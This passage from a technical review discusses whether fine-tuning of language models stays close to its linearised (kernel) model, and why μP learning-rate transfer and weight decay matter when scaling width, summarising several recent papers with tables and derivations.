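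Jang and colleagues also assume that the loss has a minimiser, which for one-hot cross-entropy on separable data requires weight decay. Weight decay here shrinks A and B towards zero, which pulls W towards its pretrained value. It is equivalent to penalising the sum of the singular values of δ. This makes it more like the distance penalty of Plenk and colleagues, which keeps the optimum finite, than ordinary weight decay, which destroys the kernel. For cross-entropy with a suitable penalty, the excess loss on new data is of order 1/√N.

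Jang and colleagues trained linearised RoBERTa models on 32 examples. The models reached the same training loss at every rank tried, but more slowly at low ranks. Because the networks were linearised from the start, these runs don't test whether ordinary fine-tuning stays linear. For that, Jang and colleagues rely on measurements by Malladi and colleagues.

### Forcing fine-tuning to stay linear

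Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add a penalty of strength λ on the distance from the pretrained weights in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. Their theory covers squared loss and gradient descent, and its bound on the gap between the network and its linearised model grows in proportion to training time. Their experiments use LoRA on RoBERTa-base with AdamW and cross-entropy, and apply the penalty only to parameters for which moving back towards their pretrained values would also lower the training loss. The table shows some of the results, with CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) first and SST-2 second. The KL divergence measures how far the network's predicted probabilities are from the linearised model's.

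| Penalty λ | Distance moved | KL divergence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 / 2.52 | 0.21 / 0.54 | 79.7 / 91.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.20 / 0.56 | 80.2 / 93.0 |
| 10 | 0.35 / 0.34 | 0.14 / 0.43 | 79.6 / 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.11 / 0.32 | 74.6 / 89.3 |

The penalty reduces weight movement as intended, with little loss of accuracy up to λ = 10, but the paper's title overstates the result. On SST-2, the weights moved about a seventh as far at λ = 10 as without a penalty, while the KL divergence fell by only a fifth, and at λ = 0.5 it rose slightly. If the KL divergence of 0.54 is the average per example, it is about the gap between a network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and a linearised model that gives it 0.55.

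Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also propose the kernel's condition number before training (its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, with a small constant added to both) as a predictor of accuracy. It tracks accuracy fairly well across datasets, but the datasets also differ in difficulty. It was much less useful within a single dataset. On Yelp reviews, it ranged from 39 to 4,167 depending on which layers were trained, while accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%.

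### Learning-rate transfer

Pretraining starts from random weights and has to create features, so developers choose scaling rules that let every layer learn. They mainly use μP to transfer learning rates. If the best learning rate does not depend on width, they can tune it on a small model and reuse it for a large one. Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A were trained with variants of μP, and Meta used an internal method called MetaP for Llama 4.

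Hayou (2026), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, gave the first proof that this works for multi-layer networks. The network is linear,

f(x) = VᵀW_L ⋯ W₁W₀x,

and gradient descent on the full dataset minimises the squared loss. Only the L middle matrices train. The best learning rate at step t is the one that gives the lowest training loss after t steps, and it transfers if it converges to a positive constant as the width n grows.

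After one step, the output is a polynomial in the learning rate η. Under μP the coefficient of η^j shrinks like n^(−(j−1)/2), so only the linear term remains in the limit. Minimising the resulting quadratic for m training examples gives

η∞ = (m/L) · yᵀKy / ‖Ky‖²,

where K here is the matrix of inner products of the inputs, divided by their dimension. At width n the best rate differs from η∞ by order 1/√n. From the second step on, higher powers of η survive. Hayou shows that the best rate still converges at any fixed step if the limiting loss has a unique minimiser, but gives no speed of convergence. Under the standard parametrisation the best rate after one step goes to zero as the width grows, and in the NTK parametrisation it grows without bound.

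The proof is hard to extend to practical training because it requires the loss to be a polynomial in η. From the second step on, the softmax error signal makes the loss non-polynomial under cross-entropy, and Adam's division does the same. Hayou's experiments with ReLU networks and Adam on synthetic data did show transfer at depths of 3, 9 and 27.

### How much μP matters in practice

In a layer with weights W, inputs X and outputs Y = WX, an update ΔW changes the outputs by ΔY = ΔW·X. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, write the relative change in the outputs as

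‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = (alignment ratio) × ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖.

The alignment ratio measures how much better the inputs align with the update than with the weights. At initialisation, it grows as the square root of the width. μP compensates by making relative updates smaller in wider networks, which for Adam means dividing the learning rate by the width.

Kosson and colleagues trained LLaMA-type language models with AdamW and found that the ratio soon falls to about 1 at every width. One reason is the batch size B. An example's own contribution to an update lines up with its input, while the contributions of the other B − 1 examples are nearly random and add up to about √(B/n) times as much, where n is the width. The infinite-width limit fixes B and lets n grow, so this interference vanishes. But their batches contained 1,048,576 tokens, so at a width of 2,048 the interference would be about 23 times as large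 as the example's own contribution if the gradients were uncorrelated.

Once the ratio is 1 at all widths, relative updates should no longer depend on width, and weight decay makes this happen. Under AdamW with learning rate η and decay λ, the weight norm approaches a value at which growth and decay balance, and the relative update is then proportional to √(ηλ). In earlier experiments, μP transferred well only with "independent" weight decay, which multiplies λ by the same factor by which μP divides η. This keeps ηλ fixed, which cancels μP's scaling later in training.

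According to Kosson and colleagues, the remaining effect of μP is a gentler start to training, similar to a longer learning-rate warm-up. They could largely replace it with an extra exponential warm-up, although training was slightly less stable at high learning rates. Lengthening the usual linear warm-up did not work as well. The extra warm-up was unnecessary for residual networks on ImageNet.

#### Standard parametrisation with large steps

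Haas, Bordt and colleagues, in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, ask why the standard parametrisation works so well without μP. Their answer depends on the loss. For SGD and networks with at least two hidden layers, they prove the following scalings with width n:

| Step size | Logits, cross-entropy | Change in hidden layers, cross-entropy | Squared loss |
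|---|---|---|---|
| n⁻¹ | Order 1 | n^(−1/2) | Stable |
| n^(−1/2) | n^(1/2) | Order 1 | Diverges |
| Larger | Diverge | Diverges | Diverges |

(The change in hidden layers excludes the first one, whose features stay fixed in the limit in the first two rows.)

In the middle row, the bounded error signal of cross-entropy keeps the gradients and activations stable. This regime has an infinite-width limit in which features change and the NTK diverges. As predicted, the best learning rates in their experiments fell roughly like n^(−1/2) under cross-entropy and like n⁻¹ under squared loss. For transformers trained with Adam, the best rate also fell roughly like n^(−1/2), but closer to n⁻¹ without trainable normalisation layers. Cross-entropy clearly beat squared loss in the standard parametrisation, but by much less under μP. This suggests that part of its usual advantage comes from the larger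 steps it permits.

The two groups disagree about how much alignment depends on width. Haas and colleagues found that it barely does, even after about 2,000 batches. They measured the accumulated update by its operator norm (the most it can stretch a vector), whereas Kosson and colleagues measured single updates by the square root of the sum of squared entries. If wider networks have updates of higher rank, alignment can stay constant with width by the first measure but fall by the second. Adam fixes the size of the entries, so the second measure is closer to what determines the right learning rate. Both groups still consider μP's learning rates a reasonable choice.

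#### Distance from the initial weights

Neither side of this dispute supports a kernel description of pretraining. Weight decay is a further problem for that description, because a linearised model expands the network around its initial weights. Weight decay multiplies those weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. In one of their comparisons, Kosson and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.004 and a decay coefficient of 0.1. A run of 20 billion tokens in batches of about a million takes about 19,000 steps. If the learning rate warms up and decays linearly, it averages half its peak, and at these settings only about 2% of the initial weights is left at the end of the run.
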